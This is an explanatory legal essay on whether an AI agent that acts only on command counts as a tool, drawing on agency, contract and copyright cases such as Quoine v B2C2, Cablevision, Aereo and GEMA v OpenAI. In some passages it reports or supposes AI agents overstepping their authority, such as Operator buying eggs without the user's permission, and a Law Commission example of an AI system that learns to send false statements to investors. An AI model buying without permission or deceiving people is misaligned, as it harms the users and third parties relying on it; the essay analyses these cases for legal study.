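# Command dependence as a legal test of autonomy, and how AI agents strain it

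## What it means to say a machine acts only when instructed

Courts, legislatures and regulators often treat a machine as a tool on the ground that it does nothing until a person tells it to, and they assign what it does to that person. "Command dependence" is a label for this property of acting only when instructed, though courts do not use the term. The reasoning works for most machines, but it has become harder to apply since companies began to sell AI agents. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a goal through a series of actions and chooses at least some of them itself.

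Suppose a woman tells an AI agent to buy her a kettle for under £40. The agent searches several shops, chooses a stovetop kettle and orders it with her card. She wanted an electric one and would have refused the order had she seen it, but the agent would have ordered nothing without her instruction. The shop wants to keep the sale, and its right to do so depends on whose act the purchase was. Lawyers settle this through attribution, which means treating an act or a state of mind as belonging to a particular person.

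In February 2025, Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler reported that he had asked Operator, an AI agent from OpenAI, to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered. It bought a dozen for $31 without his permission. OpenAI told the Post that Operator had made a mistake and occasionally failed to ask for confirmation.

Some sellers now settle the matter by contract. TechSpot reported that the American retailer Target's 2026 terms make customers pay for what an AI shopping agent orders, even if it orders the wrong thing, though the usual returns policy still applies. Without such a term, the answer has to come from general law. In *When Artificial Intelligence Buys the Wrong Thing*, Coyle (2026) looks to UK payment law, where much depends on consent and authentication. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* points to long-standing American statutes on electronic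 transactions.

### Tools and legal agents

*AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, starts from the fact that an AI system has no legal personality, so nobody can sue or prosecute it. A court deciding who is liable for the purchase must therefore look for a person behind the software. If nobody is liable for a harm, there is a "liability gap".

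The law has two established ways of connecting a person to what something or someone else does. It attributes the effects of a tool to the person using it. It also recognizes legal agents, who are persons acting on behalf of another person, the principal, under the principal's control and with the power to bind the principal. The agency scholar DeMott stresses in *Agency Law in Cyberspace* (c. 2006) that agency requires both parties to consent and to be persons. Companies and governments qualify as persons, and a child can be a legal agent even for a deal the child could not make alone. A computer program cannot be a legal agent, and agency law regards it as an "instrumentality" of its user, like a typewriter, a calculator or a fax machine.

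Treating a program as a tool rather than an agent can make its user more liable. An employer is not liable for a wrong that an employee commits on a "frolic", that is, while pursuing the employee's own ends outside the job. DeMott says a malfunctioning program is not on a frolic. Even if neither its designer nor its user anticipated what it did, the user has no more of an excuse under agency law than if a fax machine had malfunctioned.

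If the woman had sent a human assistant for the kettle, a court could ask whether the assistant reasonably believed she would want a stovetop one. It can't ask this about software, which has no beliefs to examine. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) gives the example of an assistant whose only instruction is to get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The assistant picks a courier at $150 when others charge $100 and $75. Whether the assistant had authority to spend the extra money depends on whether he or she reasonably believed the principal would want it, which is probably the case given the hurry and the thin instruction.

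The computing term "agent" obscures the legal elements of agency. The standard AI textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, defines a rational agent as one that selects the action expected to score best on some performance measure, given its perceptions and prior knowledge. This definition does not require consent, a principal or a third party. Desai and Riedl conclude that agents in the computing sense are instruments that add to a person's capacity, whereas a legal agent extends the principal's legal personality. They add that the threat of lawsuits and lost pay, which helps control human agents, has no effect on a program.

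Confusion on this point has come up in litigation. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that a discount was available, and the airline argued before a Canadian tribunal that it was not liable for information from one of its "agents, servants, or representatives". The tribunal rejected the argument in 2024. The argument would have been weak even if a human clerk had given the information, because a principal is generally liable for what a legal agent tells customers in the course of the job.

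### From command to attribution

The usual inference has three steps:

1. The machine acts only when a person commands it.
2. It therefore has no will of its own.
3. Its act therefore belongs to the person who gave the command.

A US appeals court came close to this in *Amazon v. Perplexity* in August 2026, when it said a shopping assistant "cannot operate wholly independently". *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2026) quotes the passage.

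An assistant who is told to send an urgent document may still decide how to send it, so acting only when instructed does not prove the absence of a will. *Artificial Intelligence and The Problem of Autonomy* (Chesterman, 2019) discusses *B2C2 v Quoine*, a 2019 case in which a Singapore judge found that two firms' trading programs had "no mind of their own". The programs ran when called upon, but the judge relied on the firmer ground that they did only what their programmers had specified, in a fixed manner. A program that ran when called upon and then did something its programmers had not specified would be a harder case.

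If a machine has no will, its act must be someone else's, but not necessarily the commander's. The Law Commission lists the parties who might be responsible for an AI system: the developer of the model, the supplier of its data, the firm that builds it into a product, the firm that sells the product, and the end user. A court needs some reason besides the command to pick the end user from that list.

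Allen and Widdison (1996), in *Can Computers Make Contracts?*, call it a "legal fiction" to treat a computer as a passive extension of its owner, but they see merit in the fiction. It leaves contract doctrine as it is, and the owner chose to bring the machine into the deal. It also places the risk of surprises on the people who program and control the machine, which gives them a strong incentive to police it. But they also find it needlessly harsh, because a computer may send messages that its owner thought very unlikely, and the other side is sometimes better placed to spot the error. If a vending machine drops two drinks for the price of one, for example, the buyer cannot claim that the seller has changed their mind about the price. These arguments are about risk and fairness, and they depend little on the machine's lack of a will.

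### Initiation, specification and supervision

The phrase "acts only when instructed" causes trouble partly because it combines three questions. The first is initiation, or who or what started the act. The second is specification, or how far the instruction fixed what the machine did. The third is supervision, or whether a person was watching and able to stop it. This division is only a way of sorting the law, and no court has adopted it as a test. It helps because the answers can be quite different for the same machine.

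A buyer starts each sale from a vending machine by putting in a coin, but the seller chose the goods and the price long before and usually has nobody watching. When the temperature falls, a thermostat starts the boiler without anyone prompting it, even while the household sleeps. Yet hardly anyone would say a thermostat has a will, because the householder chose the temperature and the mechanism allows only one response.

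A chatbot produces nothing until a user types, so it depends more on a command to start than the thermostat does. But the command may determine little of the output. A request for a poem about autumn, for example, fixes almost none of the words. As for supervision, the user reads the answer before relying on it, but the deployer, the firm that put the chatbot on its website, may never see it, as happened with Air Canada. If the thermostat is the clearest example of a tool among the three and the chatbot is the most doubtful, then initiation, the part of the phrase that sounds most decisive, cannot be what makes a machine a tool.

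The kettle purchase began with a command, but the command specified only the type of product and a price limit, and nobody checked the order. Fowler's eggs are a harder case for attribution because he had asked only for a search, not a purchase.

A machine can also have a human supervisor who is not actually supervising it. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. As Chesterman recounts, the car's software determined 1.3 seconds before impact that it needed to brake hard, but its emergency braking was switched off. Uber had hired a safety driver to intervene, but the system could not alert her, and the police thought she had most likely been watching a streamed video for the previous twenty minutes. A county attorney later found no basis for criminal liability on Uber's part and recommended further investigation of the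 driver, although she had made none of the car's driving decisions.

### Automatic and autonomous machines

Lawyers noticed the problem of specification well before anyone sold AI agents. Allen and Widdison distinguished automatic machines, which follow steps fixed in advance, from autonomous ones, which learn from experience, modify their own instructions and devise new ones. In their example, a stranger asks a widget merchant's computer for a price. The computer checks the stock, works out a price with a formula it has evolved for itself, accepts the stranger's order, has the widgets sent and debits the stranger's bank account. The merchant never learns of the sale.

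A contract requires two parties who intend to be bound, and it is hard to find that intention on the merchant's side. The computer cannot supply it, because a computer cannot be a party, and it is doubtful that the merchant had it, having known nothing of the sale. The remaining option is to treat the stored program as embodying the merchant's intention. This works for a vending machine, whose mechanics embody the owner's intention to sell certain goods at a certain price, and for a program instructed to accept any offer above a set figure. Allen and Widdison thought it failed for the widget computer, because a program that has changed over time without human intervention is hard to describe as the expression of anybody's intention. Under classical doctrine there would then be no contract, which they considered commercially senseless, as the buyer may neither know nor care how the computer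 arrived at its price.

Chesterman instead calls a car autonomous when it can take decisions without input from a driver. Cruise control is automated, because the driver supervises it and remains in active control of the car. He sees nothing mysterious in autonomy. For him, calling an AI system autonomous means that it takes decisions "without further input from a human", not that it takes them "by itself". The remaining questions are which decisions people have transferred to a machine, and with what safeguards.

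The word "further" leaves room for an earlier input, so a machine may wait for a command and still be autonomous once it has one, as the kettle-buying agent is. The Law Commission also allows this combination, defining autonomy as the ability to complete objectives with limited or no human input, control or oversight. Its example is an AI agent that a person directs to book a holiday, and that then picks the destination, searches for rooms and books the flights. Proving that a person gave the command therefore does not show that the system lacked autonomy.

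Chesterman's distinction also counts some systems as autonomous that Allen and Widdison's 1996 definition might not. An AI model buying a kettle does not ordinarily rewrite its own program, so a strict reading of the 1996 definition might class it as automatic. However, the model does work out new steps as it goes, which Allen and Widdison also counted as a mark of autonomy.

### What the classification decides

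DeMott names three things that agency law can attribute to a principal: a transaction, liability for a wrong, and knowledge. When a court calls a system a tool, its decision affects the attribution of all three. If the kettle agent is a tool, the woman has bought a kettle, subject to any right she has to return it or plead mistake.

Liability for harm is less automatic. The Law Commission gives the example of a thoroughly tested household robot that injures an infant while cleaning. Harm of that general kind is foreseeable, even if very unlikely. But negligence also requires a breach of duty, and a maker who took all reasonable precautions has not breached that duty. The Commission does not assume that someone should be liable in every such case, since the law already leaves some harms uncompensated.

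Treating a program as a tool can help its user when a case depends on what the user knew. In *B2C2 v Quoine*, a defect led Quoine's software to execute seven cryptocurrency trades, worth about $12 million, at 250 times the going rate. Quoine reversed the trades and pleaded mistake, which at common law required B2C2 to have known of the mistake. The programs could not know anything, so the judge asked what B2C2's programmer had known. He had written the software before the error occurred and could not have known of it, so Quoine had to pay damages. A human trader at B2C2 might well have noticed the price, and agency law would then have treated the firm as knowing what the trader knew.

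The Law Commission applies the point to criminal law with the example of a company that lets an AI system handle all its messages to investors. The system learns that false statements about the company's products win more agreements, and it sends them without any employee checking. English law makes it an offence to mislead investors knowingly or recklessly, and the offence depends on a person's state of mind, not the system's. The company knew that the system was sending messages, but it did not know about any particular one. It may not have foreseen that the system would make false statements, or may have had reason to think the risk remote. Unless prosecutors can prove knowledge or recklessness, nobody has committed the offence, even though the investors relied on false statements when they signed.

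## How contract law attributes a program's acts

In *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Company v. Alfred E. Bockhorst* (1972), the US Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit rejected the argument that a company did not know what its computer was doing. Bockhorst, a Kansas driver, had let his car insurance lapse. At about 12:45 a.m. on October 4, 1969, he had an accident in which a pedestrian died. Later that morning he mailed a check for six months' premium to State Farm's local agent and told him about the accident. The agent collected the check at about 1 p.m. and sent it to the regional office without mentioning the accident or when he had received the money. The office's computer, which had neither fact, reinstated the policy from 12:01 a.m. that day, before the accident.

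State Farm later denied that the policy covered the accident. Under Kansas law, an insurer waived its right to deny coverage only if it did so intentionally and with full knowledge of the facts. State Farm argued that it had not waived this right, because a computer's processes had unavoidably produced the reinstatement. Judge Murrah answered for the court that if a computer "does not think like a man, it is man's fault," because a computer works only on the information and directions that people supply.

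The remark is broader than the case needed. A claims adjuster and a superintendent at the regional office both knew about the accident by Monday. The reinstatement went out on Friday, and State Farm waited until November 18 to tell Bockhorst that he was not covered. The court attributed its staff's knowledge to the company, as it could have done if a clerk had typed the notice. *Bockhorst* is therefore good authority for holding a firm to its computer's output when its staff had the facts and failed to enter them, but weaker authority when nobody at the firm knew them.

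### A tool with no volition

American legislatures dealt with that harder case by statute. In 1999 the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, which drafts model laws for the states, approved the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act*. According to the law firm Proskauer, every state except New York has adopted it. The Act calls a program an "electronic agent" if someone uses it to start an action or respond to electronic messages independently, without a person reviewing what it does. Despite the name, such a program is not a legal agent. In their official comments the drafters call it a tool and hold the person who uses it responsible for the results, because the program has "no independent volition of its own".

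Under section 14 of the Act, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew of their actions or reviewed the terms. The Massachusetts legislature enacted the rule almost word for word in its own *Section 14*. The rule removes the difficulty Allen and Widdison had found with the widget merchant, who could hardly have intended a sale by his computer that he never learned about. The drafters reasoned that the necessary intention comes from programming and using the machine, so it can exist long before the sale.

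Supervision therefore makes no difference to whether a contract exists. Initiation matters only slightly more, because a party need only activate the program, which may then start deals without that party's further attention. The comments' reasoning depends mainly on specification, because the drafters assumed a program that could perform "only within the technical strictures of its preset programming".

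The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws thought this assumption might fail within the useful life of the Act, because programs might come to act autonomously. It quoted Allen and Widdison's description of computers that learn and devise new instructions. If that happened, courts could construe the definition of an electronic agent "accordingly", though it is unclear what this means. A court might include autonomous programs in the definition, and section 14 would still bind their users. Or it might decide that a program with something like volition is no longer a tool, which would remove the reason for binding the user. The wording of the statute favors including them, since it defines an electronic agent by the absence of human review and does not mention volition. Proskauer also concludes that AI agents arguably qualify.

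The phrase "programming and use" raises a further difficulty when one person programs an agent and another uses it. In one of the drafters' examples, a person's computer orders goods when it receives inventory information within set limits, so they did not need to distinguish the person who set the limits from the person who used the computer. But the woman who sent an AI agent to buy a kettle did not program it. Proskauer points out that a developer could build an agent to favor the developer's commercial partners even when their goods are poor value for the user. The developer's intention in programming the agent would then differ from the user's intention in using it. The Act's prefatory note supports attributing the deal to the user, and Proskauer doubts that such a conflict would shift liability to the developer, though a more serious one might.

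The federal E-SIGN Act leaves attribution to other law. It protects contracts made through electronic agents only if the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound".

### Trades at 250 times the going rate

In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal knew of no earlier case in which a party had pleaded one-sided mistake about a contract made by trading algorithms. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and, by its own estimate, made about 98% of the market-making trades on it, meaning trades that keep buy and sell offers available to others. On April 13, 2017, it changed some passwords but forgot to update its own trading program to match. The program could no longer read prices from other exchanges and stopped placing orders, and the exchange's list of open orders shrank over the next six days.

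B2C2 traded on the exchange with software that one of its directors, Maxime Boonen, had written almost entirely himself. The software based its prices on other people's orders. If there were too few orders, it used a fallback price Boonen had set, 10 bitcoin for one ether, another cryptocurrency. On April 19 Quoine's system calculated that two customers who had borrowed ether might be unable to repay it, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price on offer. By then, that was B2C2's fallback price. The market rate was about 0.04 bitcoin, so B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether that would normally have sold for about 12 bitcoin. The appeal court counted 13 such trades, while the trial judge had referred to seven.

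Quoine canceled the trades the next day, although its terms said a filled order was irreversible. The Singapore International Commercial Court (2019) held that the term bound Quoine as well as its customers, and that traders had to guard against the risks of algorithmic trading themselves. Quoine's best remaining defense was mistake. At common law, the mistake had to be about a fundamental term, and B2C2 had to have actually known of it. Equity, the more flexible body of rules that developed alongside the common law, can set a contract aside if the other side merely ought to have known of the mistake, but only if it also behaved unconscionably.

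Both courts looked to the programmer's knowledge because B2C2's software was deterministic. The Singapore Court of Appeal explained that such a program always produces the same output from the same input and cannot develop its own responses to changing conditions. The courts could therefore trace the price back to a decision by Boonen.

The trial judge had justified this approach by comparing trading software with a kitchen blender. When intention matters, a court considers what the person who put in the ingredients and started the blender intended. With trading software, he held, the relevant person is whoever caused it to work as it did, rather than whoever turned it on. This is a difficulty for command dependence, because the person who gave the command may not be the person whose state of mind matters. The difference did not matter in B2C2's case, since the company's programmer was also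 its director.

Kelvin Low and Eliza Mik, academics whose commentary the appeal court discussed, objected that no programmer can know of a mistake that has not happened. The majority replied that a programmer need not foresee the details of the mistake. It asked whether Boonen knew, or ought to have known, that only a mistaken trader would ever accept his fallback price, and whether he had set it to take advantage of such a trader. It also considered what was known up to the time the contract was made, so someone who learns of a mistake while the program is running, and lets it continue in order to profit, cannot rely on having been innocent when the code was written.

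Boonen passed this test. He had lowered the fallback price to 50 bitcoin and then to 10, and the trial judge accepted that its main purpose was to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. The judge called the choice opportunistic but not sinister. The majority also held that the customers had made no mistake about a term of the contract. Both sides' programs had worked as designed, and the customers had only been wrong to assume that the exchange would not fail. The majority upheld the finding that Quoine had broken its contract but reversed a separate finding of breach of trust.

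Lord Mance, a British judge sitting on the appeal, dissented. He would have asked what Boonen, or anyone in his position, would have thought if he had known the circumstances of the trades. Any trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong. B2C2 did see it, and on the morning after the trades it sent Quoine an email headed "Major Quoine database breakdown". Lord Mance wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords". He would have let Quoine undo the trades in equity, which can refuse relief when an innocent third party has since bought the goods.

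The majority thought it artificial to imagine a human looking over a deal that both sides had chosen to make without one. The two sides could have bargained for a right to review their trades but had not. This argument is a good one against professional traders who had accepted irreversible orders, but it would be less convincing against a shopper who clicked through an AI company's terms with no chance to bargain.

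### When nobody wrote the rule

The trial judge in *Quoine* expected the law to develop, particularly for a computer that could be said to have "a mind of its own". Suppose B2C2 had given the job to a language model, which produces text and can place orders by writing them. A trader tells it to keep offering ether for sale at sensible prices. It finds the list of orders almost empty and offers ether at 10 bitcoin. Nobody chose that figure, so no programmer can explain in court why he picked it.

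Making a language model repeatable would not solve the problem. A developer can, at least in principle, remove the model's randomness so that the same input always yields the same output, but the model would still work out responses to conditions nobody had planned for. The courts looked to Boonen's knowledge because he had decided what the software would do when orders ran out. The software's repeatability mattered only because it let the courts trace the software's acts to that decision.

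The engineers who trained the model would be poor substitutes for Boonen, because they work for the developer and know nothing about the ether market on a given night. The trader who wrote the instruction is a better candidate. If he had told the model to look for other people's pricing errors, a court would find in him an intention to exploit a mistake, which it did not find in Boonen. An instruction to sell at sensible prices would not show that intention.

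The majority's extended test would cover a manager who, while the model was running, saw it selling at absurd prices, understood why and left it on. It would probably not cover a manager who never looked, unless a court found that he had deliberately avoided finding out. Low and Mik had warned against a version of this result, in which any firm that contracts by algorithm becomes immune to a plea of mistake. The majority's test avoids that for programs like Boonen's, but the risk returns with a language model, and firms would have a reason not to supervise it.

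The model might even have written in its working notes that the price looked like somebody's error. The same note by a human trader would be strong evidence against B2C2, but a court following the majority could use the model's note only as evidence of what people at the firm knew or should have found out. Under Lord Mance's approach, the court would not need to make that inquiry, because the test is how a trader would have regarded the deal, not how the machine arrived at the price. But nobody could be sure a very profitable trade would stand until a judge had considered how absurd it was.

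### Attribution to whoever uses the system

The *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024), from the UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL), attributes a program's acts regardless of whether the program has volition or who programmed it. The UN Information Service (2024) describes it as a framework for automated international contracts, including those that involve AI or machines dealing with machines. The model law binds nobody until a country enacts it. Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade* reports on a new Commonwealth text meant to ease adoption of this and other recent UNCITRAL laws.

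Under Article 7, as UNCITRAL drafted it, the parties to a contract may agree on a procedure for attributing an automated system's actions. If they have not, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system "for that purpose". An unexpected outcome does not by itself prevent attribution. Article 8 deals separately with unexpected actions, and Article 7 does not displace other rules about the consequences of attribution. A user surprised by what her software did must therefore usually dispute those consequences rather than whose act it was.

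Under this rule, the kettle purchase is the woman's because she used the agent to buy a kettle. Fowler's egg purchase is less certain, because he used Operator to search for eggs, not to buy them. He could argue that he never used it for that purpose, and the seller would reply that he was using it to shop. Under the Model Law, a court therefore has to decide how broadly to describe what the user was doing, rather than whether the machine has a will, and it can at least find evidence on that question.

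Deployers have sometimes tried to attribute a system's acts to the system itself. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot gave a customer wrong information about a discount, and the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal held Air Canada responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from an ordinary page or the chatbot. The claim was for negligent misrepresentation, so the tribunal did not decide when a chatbot can make a contract. But the case shows why the airline's suggestion was unattractive: it would have left the customer with nobody to claim against.

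### Undoing a purchase by an AI agent

Proskauer gives several examples of how an AI agent might go wrong. An agent asked for two boxes of "101 Dalmatians Premium" dog food orders 101 two-packs of food for Dalmatians. Another, told to buy running shoes for under $100, pays £250. A third, asked for shares in an unlisted company, invents a ticker symbol and buys shares in whatever company the symbol belongs to. In each case the user may well be bound to the seller, and may then try to recover the money from the developer.

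American law gives buyers one special right to undo an automated purchase, and it covers only their own errors. Section 10 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act applies when an individual makes an error while dealing with another person's electronic agent, such as typing 1,000 instead of 100 on a shop's website, and has no opportunity to prevent or correct it. The individual must also report the error promptly, return the goods as instructed and not have benefited from them. The Future of Privacy Forum describes the section more broadly, as letting people avoid purchases made by AI agents if they had no opportunity to prevent or correct an error. But the official comments by the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws explain that errors by the program itself fall outside this right. Those errors come under any error-checking procedure that the parties agreed to use,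 or else under the ordinary law of mistake.

If American law applied to the kettle purchase, the woman could not use this right, because the agent made the error and she never dealt with the shop's website. The law of mistake might not help her either. Under the majority's reasoning in *Quoine*, her mistake was about how her own software would behave, not about the terms of the sale. The buyer of the running shoes might do better if the shop could have seen the $100 limit. The Future of Privacy Forum recommends technical protocols through which an AI agent can inform sellers of the limits of its authority. A shop that received the limit and charged £250 anyway would find it harder to claim it thought the buyer had agreed.

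Recovering the money from the developer is also difficult. Proskauer found that the terms for early AI devices generally disclaimed responsibility for what the products did and required users to cover claims arising from their use. A court might refuse to enforce such terms if it found them unconscionable, and the Future of Privacy Forum notes that terms placing all responsibility on the user may be open to this challenge.

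Many developers try to prevent the dispute by making the agent ask before it pays. This restores human supervision and gives the seller clear evidence of consent, but it helps the buyer only if she reads what she is approving. Proskauer expects that users may stop reading once they get used to an agent. If the woman had tapped "approve" without noticing that the kettle was a stovetop model, she would have a weaker case than if the agent had never asked her.

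## Who makes the copy when a machine obeys a command

A court can hold a user to a contract without determining who carried out each step of the deal, but under US copyright law it matters who made an unlawful copy. The maker is a direct infringer and is liable even without knowing that the copy was unlawful. Anyone who helped faces only secondary liability, or liability for another person's infringement, which requires further proof. When a machine makes a copy at a customer's command, both the customer and the machine's owner have contributed to it. US courts decide which of them made the copy by looking for volitional conduct, the causal act that makes someone its direct maker.

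### A post that spread by itself

The doctrine goes back to *Religious Technology Center v. Netcom On-Line Communication Services* (1995), decided by a federal court in California. Dennis Erlich, a former Scientology minister turned critic of the Church, posted parts of its founder's writings on Usenet, an early network of discussion groups. He dialed into a bulletin board that Thomas Klemesrud ran from home for about 500 paying users. The board connected to the internet through Netcom, a large access provider. When Erlich posted a message, software copied it to Netcom's computers and, within hours, to Usenet servers around the world. Netcom kept each message for eleven days.

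The copyright owners sued Netcom and Klemesrud as well as Erlich. Judge Whyte accepted that Netcom's computers had held copies, but he did not think Netcom had made them. In an earlier case, a repair company had infringed by switching on customers' computers, which loaded protected software into memory, whereas Netcom had only installed a system that forwarded every message in the same way. The judge compared Netcom to the owner of a photocopier who lets the public use the machine. If Netcom was a direct infringer, so was the operator of every Usenet server that passed the message on. Direct infringement therefore required "some element of volition or causation", which was missing when someone else used the defendant's system to make a copy.

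The owners had warned Netcom about Erlich, but Netcom did nothing, saying it could not shut him out without shutting out all of Klemesrud's users. The judge held that a warning could not make Netcom the maker of the copies, though it might be relevant to contributory infringement, a form of secondary liability in which knowledge matters. Supervision therefore had no bearing on who made the copy. Erlich had both decided to post (initiation) and chosen the text (specification), so the decision in *Netcom* could not show which of the two mattered more.

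### The clerk and the recorder

In March 2006 the cable company Cablevision announced a remote video recorder. When a customer pressed "record" on a remote control, Cablevision's servers would save the program on disk space set aside for that customer. Film and television companies sued, alleging only direct infringement, and a district judge ruled for them. He concluded that Cablevision did the copying, even if the customer had requested it, because the company owned and maintained the equipment, decided which channels customers could record and had a continuing relationship with them.

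The federal appeals court in New York, the Second Circuit, reversed this in *The Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings* (2008), usually known as *Cablevision*. It found that the volitional conduct could be Cablevision's, in designing, housing and maintaining the system, or the customer's, in ordering it to copy a particular program. With a home videocassette recorder (VCR), the person who presses the button makes the recording, not the manufacturer or the owner. The court did not think the remote recorder's customers were different enough from VCR users to justify holding someone else directly liable.

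The district judge had compared Cablevision to a copy shop that makes course packs for professors. The appeals court disagreed, in one of the plainest statements of command dependence in American law. It distinguished asking a shop employee for a copy, where the employee then chooses to operate the machine, from giving a command directly to a system that "automatically obeys commands and engages in no volitional conduct".

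This distinction depends on the employee's ability to refuse, which the recorder lacks. It cannot depend on who started the copying, because the employee also waits for a customer to ask. On that reasoning, a copy shop that replaced its clerk with a machine might no longer be a direct infringer, even if it sold the same course packs to the same professors.

The Second Circuit considered who controlled the content as well as whose command the machine obeyed. Cablevision chose the channels, but not the programs on them or the times they aired. It had far more control over its video-on-demand service, for which it selected individual programs in advance. The court left open whether a company might contribute so much to a copy that it should be directly liable even though someone else had made it. It was also reassured that contributory liability stood "ready to provide adequate protection to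 copyrighted works" if it read direct liability narrowly.

### A warehouse of tiny antennas

Six years later, a company called Aereo lost a copyright case even though its subscribers started each stream with a click. Aereo streamed broadcast television over the internet for a monthly fee, without a license from the copyright owners. It kept thousands of dime-sized antennas in a warehouse. When a subscriber chose a show, a server assigned her an antenna, saved a personal copy of the broadcast and streamed it to her a few seconds behind. Aereo argued that its equipment merely responded to subscribers' directions, and that the subscribers, not Aereo, were performing the programs.

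The US Supreme Court rejected the argument by six votes to three in *American Broadcasting Companies v. Aereo* (2014), a case about the exclusive right to perform a work publicly, not the right to copy it. Justice Breyer's majority opinion relied on the history of cable television. In 1968 and 1974 the Court had held that early cable systems did not "perform" the broadcasts they carried, and in 1976 Congress changed the law largely to reverse those decisions. Aereo closely resembled the systems Congress had in mind. Breyer acknowledged that those systems transmitted constantly while Aereo's did nothing until a subscriber asked for a program, but he thought the difference unimportant. He reasoned that cable viewers had also picked their programs, by turning a knob, and that neither viewers nor broadcasters could see what happened behind the screen.

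Justice Scalia, dissenting, would have applied the volitional-conduct rule. In his view, a company is directly liable only for its own volitional conduct toward the copyrighted work, which usually depends on who selected the content. Customers select what they copy on a shop's photocopier, so the shop is not the direct infringer. A video-on-demand service also responds automatically to its customers, but it is directly liable because it chose the films. Scalia compared Aereo to a copy shop that gives its customers a library card, since an antenna could pick up any freely available broadcast. He agreed that Aereo's service should not be allowed, but noted that claims of secondary liability and unlawful copying were still undecided. If those failed, he thought closing the loophole was up to Congress.

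The justices disagreed about Aereo, but under both opinions an operator could be liable even when a user's click set off the system. Breyer, writing for the majority, found that Aereo's resemblance to cable television outweighed the user's click. Scalia, dissenting, would have held an operator liable if it had chosen the content, even if its system only responded to users' commands. The majority also said that a user's involvement might well matter for other kinds of service, so the decision did not abolish the volitional-conduct rule.

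Internet Cases' *When the machine gets you in trouble* reconciles the decisions by what each system was built to do. Netcom's copying was a side effect of running a server, whereas Aereo designed its whole system around retransmitting broadcasts. On this view, *Amazon v. Perplexity*, in which a court attributed a shopping assistant's access to its user, is closer to *Netcom*. The theory is useful but does not fit *Cablevision* well. The Second Circuit described the remote recorder as a system that "exists only to produce a copy", yet held that the customer made the copies.

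### What a prompt commands

A photocopier reproduces the page a customer brings to it. Someone who asks a chatbot for the lyrics of a song supplies only the title, and any lyrics that appear come from the model or from something it has looked up. A user who pastes in a poem and asks for it back supplies the whole text, as the photocopier's customer does. Another user might ask for a cheerful song about snow and receive somebody's existing lyrics almost word for word, having chosen neither the song nor the words. All three users started the process with a prompt, so the question of who started it cannot distinguish these cases.

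In March 2026, the National Law Review's *Could End Users of Generative AI Systems Face Copyright Infringement Liability* reported that US courts had not directly decided whether the person who wrote the prompt is the infringer. It found support in *Cablevision* for treating the user as the person who pressed the button, especially if the prompt was designed to extract a known work. As an argument against this, it noted that a user can steer the output but not dictate it. The US Copyright Office, considering the separate question of whether a prompt makes its writer an author, has compared the user to someone who commissions an artist.

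Comparing a model to an artist fits awkwardly with *Cablevision*. An artist, like a clerk in a copy shop, makes their own choices and can refuse the job. If a model resembles an artist more than a photocopier, the user's command should count for less. But a model is not a person and cannot be the infringer. A court that did not blame the user would have to find volitional conduct in what the developer or deployer did before the prompt, such as selecting the training data.

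Scalia's example of video on demand offers some support for this. The customer names the film and presses the button, but the operator is directly liable because it put the film in the catalogue. A developer could reply that it gathered its training text in bulk and no more chose the song's lyrics than Netcom chose Erlich's post. This reply has some force, but Erlich sent his text to Netcom, while the developer collected the lyrics itself.

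### Lyrics on request

The Munich regional court, LG München I (2025), faced this question in *GEMA v OpenAI*. GEMA, which manages rights for German composers and lyricists, sued over the lyrics of nine songs. Its lawyers had asked ChatGPT simple questions, such as what the lyrics or chorus of a named song were. Some tests used custom versions of the chatbot with online search switched off. ChatGPT produced altered versions of the lyrics. According to Euronews (2025), OpenAI argued that users were responsible because the chatbot could not have produced the lyrics without their input.

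The court disagreed. According to its press release, available in English in Piracy Monitor's *GEMA wins against OpenAI in German music copyright lawsuit*, the OpenAI companies ran the models, had trained them on the lyrics, and were responsible for their architecture and for the memorization of the lyrics. The models, not the simple prompts, generated the specific content. The legal test was *Tatherrschaft*, or control over the act. Förster (2026), a German law professor, writes that the ruling makes OpenAI a direct infringer, while users merely trigger the copy.

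The Munich judgment does not make operators responsible for everything their models produce. According to its headnotes, control can pass to a user who provokes an infringing output, though a simple prompt is not enough. The decision is not final because it is on appeal to the Munich Higher Regional Court.

The same court considered much more detailed prompts in July 2026, in a case GEMA brought against Suno, an American company whose AI model generates songs (LG München I, 2026). GEMA's staff and lawyers entered each song's original lyrics, its title and a style, such as "80s, Synth pop, male voices" for "Forever Young". They entered the same prompt 176 times for "Atemlos durch die Nacht" and 124 times for "Big in Japan". GEMA said it then picked the outputs that showed the infringement most strikingly.

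The court ordered Suno to stop reproducing the works in its outputs, even though the testing looks much like provoking an infringement. The order is easier to understand because GEMA was suing over the music. Its testers' prompts supplied the lyrics but no melody, harmony or rhythm, and GEMA argued that the lyrics affected only the stress of the syllables. Even a detailed user command therefore did not clear Suno, because the disputed music came from its system.

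An English court reached a similar answer about trademarks in *Getty Images v Stability AI* in November 2025. Getty had also claimed that images from Stability's generator, Stable Diffusion, infringed the copyright in its photographs, but it dropped that claim before the trial ended, according to Clifford Chance's *AI and copyright*. The trademark claim concerned generated images that carried versions of Getty's watermarks. Stability blamed the users whose prompts had produced the images. The judge held that Stability itself was using the marks, though she found only limited infringement. Trademark law has its own test of use, so the ruling does not decide who makes a copy, but the judge rejected the same attempt to pass responsibility to whoever typed the prompt.

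### When helping is no longer enough

American courts have mostly not had to choose between the user and the developer. In July 2026 Clifford Chance found no final US decision on liability in any generative AI copyright case, even at first instance. Two of the leading cases involved little infringing output. The authors who sued Anthropic did not allege that its chatbot Claude had given users infringing copies, because the company filtered what went into the model and what came out. In the case against Meta, an expert tried to make its models recite the plaintiffs' books but could extract no more than 50 words and punctuation marks.

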